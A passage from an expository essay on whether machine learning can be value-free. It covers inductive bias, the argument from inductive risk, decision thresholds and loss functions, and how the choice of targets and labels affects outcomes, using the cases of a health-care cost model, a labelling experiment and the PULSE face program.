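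The claim about equal expected accuracy inherits the problem with equal weights. Equal weights also give contradictory probabilities when the same problem is described differently. Suppose the hospital uses two labels, "intensive care" and "no intensive care". Equal weights give an unseen kind of patient a chance of one half of avoiding intensive care. If the hospital instead divides intensive care admissions into morning, afternoon and night, there are four labels and the chance falls to one quarter, although the patients and the facts are the same. Declaring one set of labels correct would remove the contradiction, but it would also add an assumption about the problem, and the theorem was supposed to apply because there were none. Dotan could reply that non-epistemic values determine the correct set, but this presupposes that choosing a hypothesis requires such values, which is the question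 at issue.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument can survive without equal accuracy. It requires only that accuracy can't settle the choice of rule without further assumptions, which the weaker theorem is enough to show. The next step is more difficult, because designers rarely start without any relevant knowledge. A doctor who knows how failing circulation and failing lungs make each other worse has a reason to prefer the count rule to the exact-match rule. The reason is a belief about patients which, if true, means the count rule will make fewer mistakes. It is not a moral or political reason, or an appeal to simplicity.

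One could ask where the doctor got this belief. The doctor learned it from earlier cases with the help of earlier assumptions, and one could ask where those came from, and so on forever. The challenge then looks like Hume's. Dotan denies that they are the same, but Sterkenburg regards the theorem as just a more precise statement of the old lesson about underdetermination. If that is right, the argument holds epistemic reasons to a standard that no reason of any kind has met.

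### Separating epistemic from non-epistemic values

Johnson reaches the same conclusion by arguing that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from other values, rather than that epistemic values are insufficient to settle what is learned. The idea comes from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list of virtues for theories with a feminist one. Kuhn valued consistency with accepted theories, while Longino's list includes novelty, which favours theories that differ from accepted ones. Kuhn also valued simplicity, while Longino's list favours a readiness to recognise different kinds of things. Johnson draws two arguments from this comparison.

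The justificatory argument is about the choice between the lists. Feminist scientists may prefer novelty because the accepted theories helped to keep women in a subordinate place. Those who prefer consistency with accepted theories are, knowingly or not, content with the theories that did so. Either way, according to Johnson, a social or political value guides the choice of standard, so neither standard is purely epistemic. Anyone who defends Kuhn's list as the epistemic one has to explain why only epistemic standards should count, and each answer raises the same question again.

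Designers of learning systems may prefer a model with a small, fixed number of parameters because it is simple, or one whose form adapts to the data because it can capture more variety. Johnson expects that a designer who has to defend this preference will end up discussing the program's purpose and where people will use it, which are partly social and political matters.

The constitutive argument holds that even a designer who sincerely follows an epistemic standard may adopt social values along with it, because what the standard means in practice depends on the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for the average difference between men's and women's metabolism, and the recommended dose was the same for both. About twenty years later, research on sleeping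 drugs and driving found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have taken. Many women who took the drug at night still had enough of it in their bodies the next morning to make them unsafe drivers. According to Johnson, the researchers were following the value of simplicity, which favours positing as few kinds of thing as possible, and because their society treated men as the standard case, the one kind they posited was male.

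Johnson compares simplicity to a postcode, which doesn't mention race but can stand in for it where people of different races live in different districts. Simplicity can likewise stand in for an existing hierarchy. A loss function can also incorporate a society's values. A designer may want it to match the real harm that errors cause, but that harm depends on how the society treats people.

The Ambien case is better evidence that people applied epistemic standards badly than it is for Johnson's broader conclusion. The assumption that one dose would suit everyone was false, and measurements of the drug in women's blood would have been enough to expose it. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to reject the assumption. But someone has to think of checking an assumption before the evidence can refute it, and social position affects which assumptions people notice.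 That makes values a cause of the mistake. The constitutive argument also requires that values were part of what simplicity meant in that setting.

### Filling the gap without values

The argument that values must settle what the data leave open is missing a step, as the philosopher Kristen Intemann pointed out in 2005. A gap in the evidence shows that scientists need background assumptions, but these need not be value judgements. In the hospital example, a wish to treat all patients fairly may be a very good reason to look harder at those with low oxygen, but it is not evidence about whether they will need intensive care.

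Sterkenburg, who cites Intemann, adds an example adapted from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist examines one sample of a salt and finds that its crystals have a certain form. One sample is very little data, but it is enough to support a conclusion about every sample of the salt if the chemist already accepts the principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. This assumption is a claim about crystals, and it is either true or false.

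Johnson notes that Norton also warns against calling the standards of induction "values", because the word suggests that they are ends in themselves and that scientists may choose freely among them, when they are supposed to be means to the truth. The argument against separating two kinds of values works only if inductive assumptions are values, and Sterkenburg doubts that designers have to see them that way.

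A sceptic can still ask what justifies the principle about crystals, then what justifies its support, and so on. Johnson suggests that the chain has to stop somewhere, and that the decision to stop is practical and so depends on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg calls this a natural suggestion but points out that it assumes an account of justification on which designers must actively decide where to stop, when they may simply rely on what they know about the subject. And if no epistemic reason can meet the sceptic's demand, no moral or political reason can either, because one that did would have solved Hume's problem.

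### Learning rules and the assumptions people give them

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many standard learning algorithms need two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. The discussion so far has left out the second. The most basic of these algorithms, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the candidate rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

The hospital's five labelled combinations show how the two inputs work together. If the analysts allow only rules of the form "yes if the patient has at least k signs", only the rule with k = 2 makes no errors on the records, so the method returns the count rule. If they instead allow only rules of the form "yes if the patient has every sign on this list", only the rule that lists a fast heart rate and low blood pressure makes no errors, so the method returns the pair rule. The data and the method are the same in both cases, but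 the two rules classify patients with low oxygen and one other sign differently.

Sterkenburg uses this division to show where epistemic reasons enter machine learning. The general learning rule, here "choose the candidate with the fewest errors", can have an epistemic justification that holds in any field. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning succeeds, provides one. Suppose the training cases are independent draws from a single population, the set of candidates is not too rich, and there are enough cases. Then the chosen candidate's error on new cases will very probably be close to the lowest any candidate in the set can achieve, whatever the population is like. No such guarantee exists for choosing the candidate with the most errors. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it only compares the chosen candidate with others in the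 set, all of which may be bad.

The inductive bias enters through the choice of candidate rules, which is specific to the subject. Sterkenburg argues that this choice can have an epistemic motive, the belief that one of the candidates will be accurate for the problem at hand. Simplicity also plays a different role here, because a smaller set of candidates provably gives a stronger guarantee. A preference for simple sets therefore does not have to rest on taste or on a general faith that the world is simple.

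### The digit recogniser

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a system that read digits on mail from images of 16 by 16 pixels. Even if every pixel had been purely black or white, there would have been 2²⁵⁶ possible images, a number with 78 digits, so no training set could have covered more than a tiny fraction of them.

The designers narrowed the set of candidates by using what they knew about shapes. People can recognise a digit by detecting small local features, such as the end of a stroke, and combining them. A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts, and a digit that moves slightly to the left is still the same digit. The designers built these facts into a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors, with the same parameters, across the whole image. Sharing parameters left fewer to set, and the designers wrote that their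 approach "increases the probability of correct generalization". Sterkenburg considers this a clear case of an inductive bias that people chose because they expected it to make the system more accurate.

Sterkenburg concedes that this account is incomplete. In theory, the designers should choose the candidate with the fewest errors, but they could not search for it directly. Their training method, gradient descent, changes the parameters in small steps, based on whether each small change would improve or worsen the result. A tiny change usually leaves the number of errors the same, so an error count cannot guide these steps. The designers instead used the average squared difference between the network's ten output numbers and the desired ones. They also had to choose the parameters' starting values and the mathematical function that each unit in the network applies. Their choices were reasonable,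 but others would have been too, and they chose partly for computational convenience. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Wendy Parker.

Theorists assume that data are drawn independently from a single population, partly because this makes the mathematics manageable, but for some real problems the assumption is plainly wrong. In the postal case, the training images came from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and someone had to judge that this sample was representative enough. The designers attributed some failures to styles of handwriting that were missing from the training set.

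How much these concessions matter depends on what counts as a value. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. If practical goods such as low cost count as non-epistemic values, as they do on the usual definition, then values help shape even this modest learning algorithm. But wanting to finish the computation in a reasonable time is very different from the hierarchies that concern Longino and Johnson. To connect the two, a critic would have to show that the convenient choice also favoured somebody.

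Sterkenburg also admits that it is hard to separate setting the problem from solving it. In principle, designers first decide what counts as an error and then design an algorithm to avoid errors, but in the digit recogniser they replaced one measure of error with another to suit the algorithm. If decisions at different stages affect each other, then social considerations that belong to the purpose of a system can plausibly influence the learning algorithm too. The distinction between the general rule and the specific assumptions has also become less clear since 1989. Current networks often have so many parameters that the set of candidates excludes very little, yet they still do well on new cases, partly, it seems, because the training procedure itself favours some candidates over others.

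Sterkenburg thinks that epistemic reasons remain epistemic even when non-epistemic reasons are also present. A bank that gives up some accuracy for a cheaper model still has an epistemic reason to want accuracy. This analysis leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which Sterkenburg says is generally considered the strongest argument for values in science.

### Assuming that the future resembles the past

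Most of this debate concerns the assumptions used to choose one generalisation from many. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti instead examines the underlying assumption that the future will resemble the past, and argues that it can itself be ethically loaded.

In the natural sciences, it is usually harmless to assume that new cases will resemble known ones. Biologists do this when they train models to find the places in DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene. But courts use similar methods to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, based on what similar people did before. Ratti objects that this treats a person's future as a continuation of other people's pasts and leaves no room for the person to regret what they did and plan to live differently. Better data or a fairer measure of error would not answer this objection, because it applies to any prediction of the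 defendant's conduct from past cases. Ratti takes this as a reason not to use machine learning for some decisions about people.

The argument is about when to rely on prediction, so it could succeed even if every choice inside the learning algorithm had a purely epistemic justification. It also applies to human decisions. A judge who treats remorse as a sign that a defendant will not reoffend, because remorseful defendants have rarely reoffended, is relying on the past. To avoid this, the judge would have to count remorse as relevant to what the defendant deserves, whatever it indicates about future crime.

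## Deciding which errors matter more

A prediction may be wrong even when everyone agrees it is worth making, and some errors do more harm than others. Failing to flag a dying patient is usually worse than keeping an intensive-care bed free for a patient who turns out not to need it. The argument from inductive risk starts from this difference in harm. Its only other premises are that a learning algorithm's conclusions are uncertain and that somebody has to decide when they are certain enough, so it doesn't depend on a theory of where the algorithm's assumptions come from.

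### From Rudner to Douglas

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form. Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. Scientists choose which problems to study, and they have personal preferences like everyone else, but a critic can reply that these facts do not belong to scientific method itself. Rudner's argument is about a step within the method:

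1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

To support the fourth step, Rudner argues that we should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wonders how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

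*Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Its main example, which Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) summarise in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, is the testing of dioxin on animals. Toxicologists have to choose how strong a statistical result must be before they conclude that the chemical increased cancer rates. A lenient standard produces more false positives, which could lead to needless regulation and costs for industry, while a strict one produces more false negatives, which could harm public health. Douglas holds that toxicologists should set the standard partly by how bad they consider each of these outcomes.

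The philosopher Joyce Havstad set out Douglas's argument step by step in 2022 and judged it valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. Brown and Stegenga (2024), in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, found a gap. Havstad had moved from "it is not the case that scientists ought not to consider the consequences of error" to "scientists ought to consider them". The first statement only gives permission. It may be false that Nancy ought not to go free-diving, but it does not follow that she ought to go. Their repaired version runs roughly as follows:

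1. If scientists had no duty to consider the predictable consequences of error, they would not be responsible for their actions as scientists.
2. If they were not responsible for those actions, they would not have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
3. They do have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
4. So they ought to consider the predictable consequences of error.
5. Where this means weighing non-epistemic consequences, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role in the internal stages of science.
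6. In the cases Douglas discusses, errors clearly have such consequences.
7. So in those cases, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role in the internal stages of science.

Brown and Stegenga agree that this argument is sound, but one still defends a version of the value-free ideal and the other rejects it in every form. For machine learning, the sixth premise matters most because it limits the conclusion to cases where errors have clear practical consequences. Sorting images of distant galaxies may not be such a case, so the argument alone cannot establish that every learning procedure contains a value choice.

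### A threshold for treatment

In a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category, a number expresses the decision about how much evidence is enough. Suppose a model estimates a probability p that a patient has a disease, and a doctor must decide whether to treat the patient. Correct decisions have a loss of zero. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive (a false alarm), with a loss of c_FP. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative (a miss), with a loss of c_FN.

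If the doctor treats, there is a chance of 1 − p that the patient is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the doctor does not treat, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Treating is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the doctor should treat when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose a patient has a 0.3 chance of disease. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the doctor should not treat. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and the doctor should treat. The decision changes when a miss becomes 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. Two doctors who agree on the probability will therefore disagree about treatment if one thinks a miss is twice as bad and the other thinks it is three times as bad.

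Medical records can help to estimate the consequences of each kind of error, such as how many untreated patients die and how many treated patients suffer side effects. But they do not establish how many needless treatments are as bad as one death.

### Costs in training

Developers can apply such a threshold after training, or build the costs into the training. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) examines the second method, cost-sensitive training. The developer fills in a cost matrix, a table that gives a cost for each combination of the model's answer and the correct one. The learning algorithm then searches for the parameters with the lowest total cost.

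Karaca's main example is a bank classifying loan applicants as low-risk or high-risk. A bank that values financial risk-taking over security will treat rejecting a low-risk customer as a worse error than accepting a high-risk one. A cautious bank will do the opposite. Given the same records of past customers, the two banks will end up with different parameters and therefore different models. Karaca concludes that developers have to make social value judgements to decide how much each error matters, so values enter while the model is being built, before anyone decides whether to adopt it. But Karaca also thinks that some steps are free of such values, such as measuring how well a model fits its test data, which only requires comparing its answers with the correct ones.

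Karaca defines cost-insensitive training as training with equal costs for the different errors, and says that it aims to maximise predictive accuracy. Equal costs are still a choice, even though developers who specify no costs may seem to be pursuing a purely epistemic goal. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that clears everyone makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate, though Karaca calls such a model useless. Another model finds nine of the ten cancers but raises 50 false alarms, so it makes 51 errors and is 94.9% accurate. With equal costs, the first model is better. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the second is better, because its total cost is 59 and the first model's is 90.

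Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible has an epistemic reason to count all errors equally. That seems reasonable for a model that nobody will act on. But a hospital that plans to act on the answers needs some reason to think that the two kinds of error are about equally bad for patients, and this is a judgement about harm. The developers may have counted errors equally without consciously making that judgement, but the model still suits only people for whom the errors are about equally bad.

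A cut-off that looks purely statistical can also imply how much worse one kind of error is than another. Cheng and colleagues' cut-off, for example, maximised the share of true cases caught plus the share of non-cases cleared. If one patient in ten is a true case, each miss lowers that sum nine times as much as each false alarm, so the method gives a miss nine times the weight. If one patient in a hundred is a true case, a miss gets 99 times the weight. This weighting depends on how rare the condition is, not on how much harm each error does.

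### Reporting probabilities

Karaca's bank model outputs only "accept" or "reject". Many other models output a probability, and their developers can let the user choose the threshold. Jeffrey (1956) made a similar reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to consider how serious the possible errors are, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, which other people can combine with their own values.

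In Jeffrey's example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is free of active virus is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, but the evidence might be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children. If the laboratory simply "accepts" the hypothesis, it has to pick one standard of evidence for both uses, whereas reporting a probability lets the doctor and the vet each decide. Jeffrey thought this problem was even worse for scientific laws, which bear on many different decisions.

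Johnson applies the reply to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American judges. According to the developer's guide, case management has five steps and the score is used only in the first, assessment, leaving interpretation and planning to officials. A judge could use the same score to decide on bail, where a false alarm might keep someone in jail, or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble, where it might only waste a place on a programme.

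Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence does not involve accepting anything. Their critics object that real scientists are not ideal reasoners with exact probabilities in their heads, and that in practice they settle on an estimate. Johnson suggests that computers may come closer to the ideal, so Jeffrey's reply may work better for machine learning than for science. Some philosophers of science still defend the reply, including Hatchwell (2024) in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

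Rudner's answer does seem weak when applied to a single output. When a neural network calculates a probability of 0.3 for a patient, nobody has to accept a hypothesis about that patient. But the developers have already accepted many other things, including that the records are reliable and that they have tested the model enough. Karaca quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argues that probabilities depend on accepting data, background knowledge and probability models. Suppose the correct probability for the patient was 0.05. A doctor who treats patients above a threshold of 0.1 would then treat someone who should have been left alone. The more harm such mistakes would do, the more testing the hospital should demand before it releases the model.

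Jeffrey's reply also depends on what users do with the probabilities. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, whatever the guide says about leaving decisions to them. And if the screen shows only "low", "medium" or "high", someone has already chosen two cut-offs. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must report results.

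### Thresholds hidden in the loss function

If a model that reports probabilities got every one right, developers could train it without judging which errors are worse. When it can't get them all right, their choice of loss function affects which users the model works well for. Common loss functions for probabilities are weighted sums of the losses from decisions at every possible threshold.

To see this, take a user with threshold t, and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. By the formula for treatment, these costs make t the correct threshold. Now suppose the model reports a probability q for a patient who turns out to be sick. Every user with a threshold above q fails to treat and incurs a cost of 1 − t. If the patient turns out to be healthy, every user with a threshold of q or below treats needlessly and incurs a cost of t. Let w(t) be the weight given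 to threshold t. The sums are then

- for a sick patient, ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, with t running from q to 1;
- for a healthy patient, ∫ t w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to q.

If w(t) = 2 for every threshold, the results are (1 − q)² and q², which is the squared error. If w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log loss, the usual loss for language models. Log loss gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5, so it puts more emphasis than squared error does on users for whom one error is far worse than the other.

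Both losses are lowest on average when the model reports the true probabilities, so a perfect model would do best on both. Imperfect models can rank differently on the two losses. Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models, and half its patients have a true chance of disease of 0.02 while the other half have a true chance of 0.5. The last two columns show each model's average loss above that of a perfect model.

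| | Report for patients at 0.02 | Report for patients at 0.5 | Extra squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0205 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0050 | 0.0102 |

Model A scores better on squared error, and model B scores better on log loss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the treatment threshold is 0.01, and model A would wrongly leave the low-risk patients untreated, while model B would not. But if false alarms are slightly worse than misses, so that the threshold is 0.55, model B would needlessly treat the patients whose true chance is 0.5, and model A would not.

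The example shows that the choice of loss function can favour some users over others even when the model outputs a probability and users set their own thresholds. It does not show that justifying the choice requires moral or practical values, since a developer may have good, purely statistical reasons for preferring log loss.

### Believing and acting

The philosopher Isaac Levi made a different reply to Rudner in 1960. He distinguished between accepting a hypothesis as true and acting on it, and held that only decisions about action require moral or practical values. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton (2021) similarly objects that Rudner uses "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports what the evidence supports. Physicists accept that electrons have a certain spin without thinking about human welfare, and Niels Bohr could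 hardly have demanded stronger evidence for his 1913 model of the atom because it would one day help people build nuclear bombs. Ethical questions arise when scientists act in ways that affect society, such as by recommending a procedure in a drug manual. Norton concludes that they then make value judgements as members of society.

Levi and Norton may be right about science, but their distinction does little to keep values out of most classifiers. The threshold in a model that flags patients for treatment is set to guide action, and Levi and Norton agree that values belong in decisions about how to act. They could say that the threshold is not part of science. People who think values are embedded in machine learning can accept this, because their claim is about systems that people build and use.

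The same is true of a recent criticism by Uygun Tunç and Tunç. They argue that the inductive risk argument adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible, and that fallibility alone does not make the value-free ideal untenable. They see no reason to think that social values could settle a scientific question that evidence cannot, especially since people disagree about values too. They also point out that scientists usually look for support from several methods before accepting a theory, rather than relying on one result that passed a statistical threshold. But a doctor with a patient at 0.3 cannot wait for scientists to reach a consensus, because not treating the patient is also a decision with its own expected harm.

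In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the consequences of error matter even when researchers only want to understand something. Sullivan focuses on opaque models, which are so complex that people cannot tell how they reach their outputs, and mainly compares two neural networks trained in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The other classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and its developers hoped to support a theory that hormones influence sexual orientation.

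Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan therefore thinks that before researchers accept the sexual orientation model's results as evidence of such a link, they need stronger evidence from outside the model that the link is real and a more careful check of which pattern the model uses. When the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected the output, they found that the model relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle, which gave little support to a theory about facial structure.

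That discovery is an ordinary epistemic reason to reject the explanation, even if nobody could be harmed. In Sullivan's comparison, the risk of harm determines how hard researchers should look, but what they find depends on the model. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) makes the related point that the argument from inductive risk may not undermine the value-free ideal at all, because both assume that social values should never help determine what the evidence is. Another of Sullivan's examples challenges this assumption. A study of racial bias in American police stops used officers' records of each driver's race. The researchers thought that drivers' own answers, or a third person's judgement from a licence photograph, might have produced fewer errors. Sullivan argues that choosing which record to treat as correct involves social and political views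 about race.

### Groups and text

The argument is harder to apply when a system does not classify anything as true or false. When Cheng and colleagues sorted their patients into five groups, no patient had a correct group, so there were no misses or false alarms to weigh against each other. Errors become possible when someone draws a conclusion from the groups, for example that patients in one of them can safely wait for surgery. If the analysts know that doctors will use the groups this way, they have a reason to consider the possible harm when they choose how many groups to make. With too few groups, doctors may treat patients alike who need different care, and with too many, they may treat patients differently because of chance variation. If the analysts only want to explore the records, the premise about clear practical consequences may be false, in which case the argument does not apply.

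A language model resembles Jeffrey's ideal scientist because it gives a probability to each possible next word. Unless the developers add weights, its training also gives roughly equal weight to errors with different consequences. If the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.01, the log loss is the same whether the word was part of a drug dose or a joke. But a chatbot has to produce actual words, and if it wrongly tells a user that their chest pain is harmless, the user may die. Developers who decide when the chatbot should answer and when it should send the user to a doctor are setting a threshold much like the one for treatment. However, they usually do not know what each user will do with the answer, since the user could be a novelist who wants realistic dialogue or someone having a heart attack.

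## Choosing targets, labels and measures of success

Someone has to decide what a model should predict and which answers count as correct before anyone can weigh misses against false alarms. In supervised learning, researchers have changed one of these decisions, kept everything else the same, and measured the difference.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so they use models to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems apply these models to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one commercial model of this kind.

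The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, with race left out, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients with the same score. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which at the median score averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients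 with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Possible reasons for the lower spending include poverty, poor transport, discrimination by doctors and distrust among patients.

To isolate the effect of the target variable, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same two thirds of their data, again without race, changing only what the models predicted. The table describes the roughly 3% of the remaining patients whom each model ranked highest.

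| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The study's abstract gives a larger change in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

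Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they did little to correct the under-enrolment of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, with an excess of 48,772. When the researchers and the company replaced cost as the target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a later method for catching such problems early. In the same case, it picked out the less biased target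 from the records of only 1,024 patients.

Whether the use of cost was a measurement error depends on the programme's purpose. If the developers wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was a poor stand-in and should be replaced because it gives wrong answers. But the programme was also meant to save money, and future cost is a reasonable target for that purpose. Developers cannot determine from insurance records whether a nurse's time should go to the patients who will cost most or to those who are most ill. Nor can they decide by comparing the three models' accuracy, because each model was the best at predicting its own target. The moderate version of the claim about values is fully true in this case, because epistemic reasons did not determine the choice of target, and that choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

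Not every target involves such a choice. The designers of the postal digit recogniser wanted it to identify the digit the writer had meant, and no alternative target served a different group of people.

### Asking people for labels

Insurance claims already record a patient's costs, but for many other targets, developers pay people to supply the labels, and the answers depend on how developers ask the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of asking. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, rules about dogs in a block of flats, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

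For each code, the researchers took 2,000 images or short texts and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty people judged each item in each of two conditions:

- In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant had reported at least one feature.
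- In the normative condition, participants read the code and said whether the item broke it.

The descriptive method produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should agree, since an item breaks the code exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, participants who saw the code were also less likely to report that the feature was present. The gap remained when the researchers told a third group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school, so missing context does not explain it.

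The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often reported a violation where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data.

Part of this result follows from the choice of test. A model trained on one kind of label usually does worse when tested against the other. Someone who thinks people are too lenient about rules could treat the descriptive labels as correct, and the ranking would probably reverse. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first, then apply the rule, or to judge first and give reasons afterwards. The codes were fictional. Because companies disclose little about labelling, the researchers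 could identify only a few real systems that use factual labels for this purpose.

Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that developers can avoid value judgements by asking labellers only for facts. In these settings, that method produced a system that was stricter than people were when they applied the rule themselves. One explanation the researchers offer is that people were lenient in doubtful cases when judging guilt because a wrong finding may hurt someone, whereas a wrong description is merely a mistake. If that is right, the labellers had already weighed the harm of errors before any developer set a threshold.

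### Whether only data are biased

Obermeyer and colleagues thought developers could fix the health-care model by changing its labels, without a new training technique. Some computer scientists hold the more general view that unfair outputs come from the data and the learning algorithm only passes them on. A much-discussed dispute over this view began in June 2020 with PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE cannot recover the lost detail. According to the AI Incident Database, it instead generates a new face that matches the original picture when pixelated, and many different faces meet that condition. From a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it generated the face of a white man.

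Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He argued that PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that one cannot reduce harms to dataset bias.

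In the messages that followed, collected by the online AI magazine The Gradient, LeCun explained that data were the main source of bias in modern systems but not the only one. Older systems depended on features that people designed by hand, while current networks learn their own from raw inputs. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. The two sides were therefore closer than the first messages suggested, but LeCun still maintained that choosing one standard type of pixel-based model over another would not make a system favour certain types of people.

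PULSE itself provides evidence on both sides. Its developers blamed unbalanced data, and according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90% after they trained it on more diverse faces. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same pixelated photograph and face generator by starting the search at different random points.

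The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a more general objection about the loss function, writing that even with pictures of the whole American population, a squared-error loss would make almost everyone look white, while an absolute-error loss might make more people look Black. A small calculation supports the point that the choice of loss matters, but in this example the effect runs the opposite way. Suppose that a blurred patch of skin could come from two kinds of face, and that the true brightness is 0.8 in 70% of the training pictures and 0.2 in the other 30%. If the model has to give one answer, the average squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.62, and the average absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.8. With the same data, squared error therefore produces a blend of the two values, while absolute error produces the majority's value and ignores the minority. PULSE does not average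 faces in this way, so the calculation does not explain the picture of Obama.

The fullest reply to the view that bias is only in the data came a year later from Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. Hooker accepts that the trouble often starts with data in which some groups are rare, but argues that design decisions can enlarge or reduce the resulting disparity. The examples include:

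- Compression. Developers often shrink a trained network by removing some of its connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Hooker and colleagues found that compressed models kept their performance on the most frequent features at the expense of less common groups.
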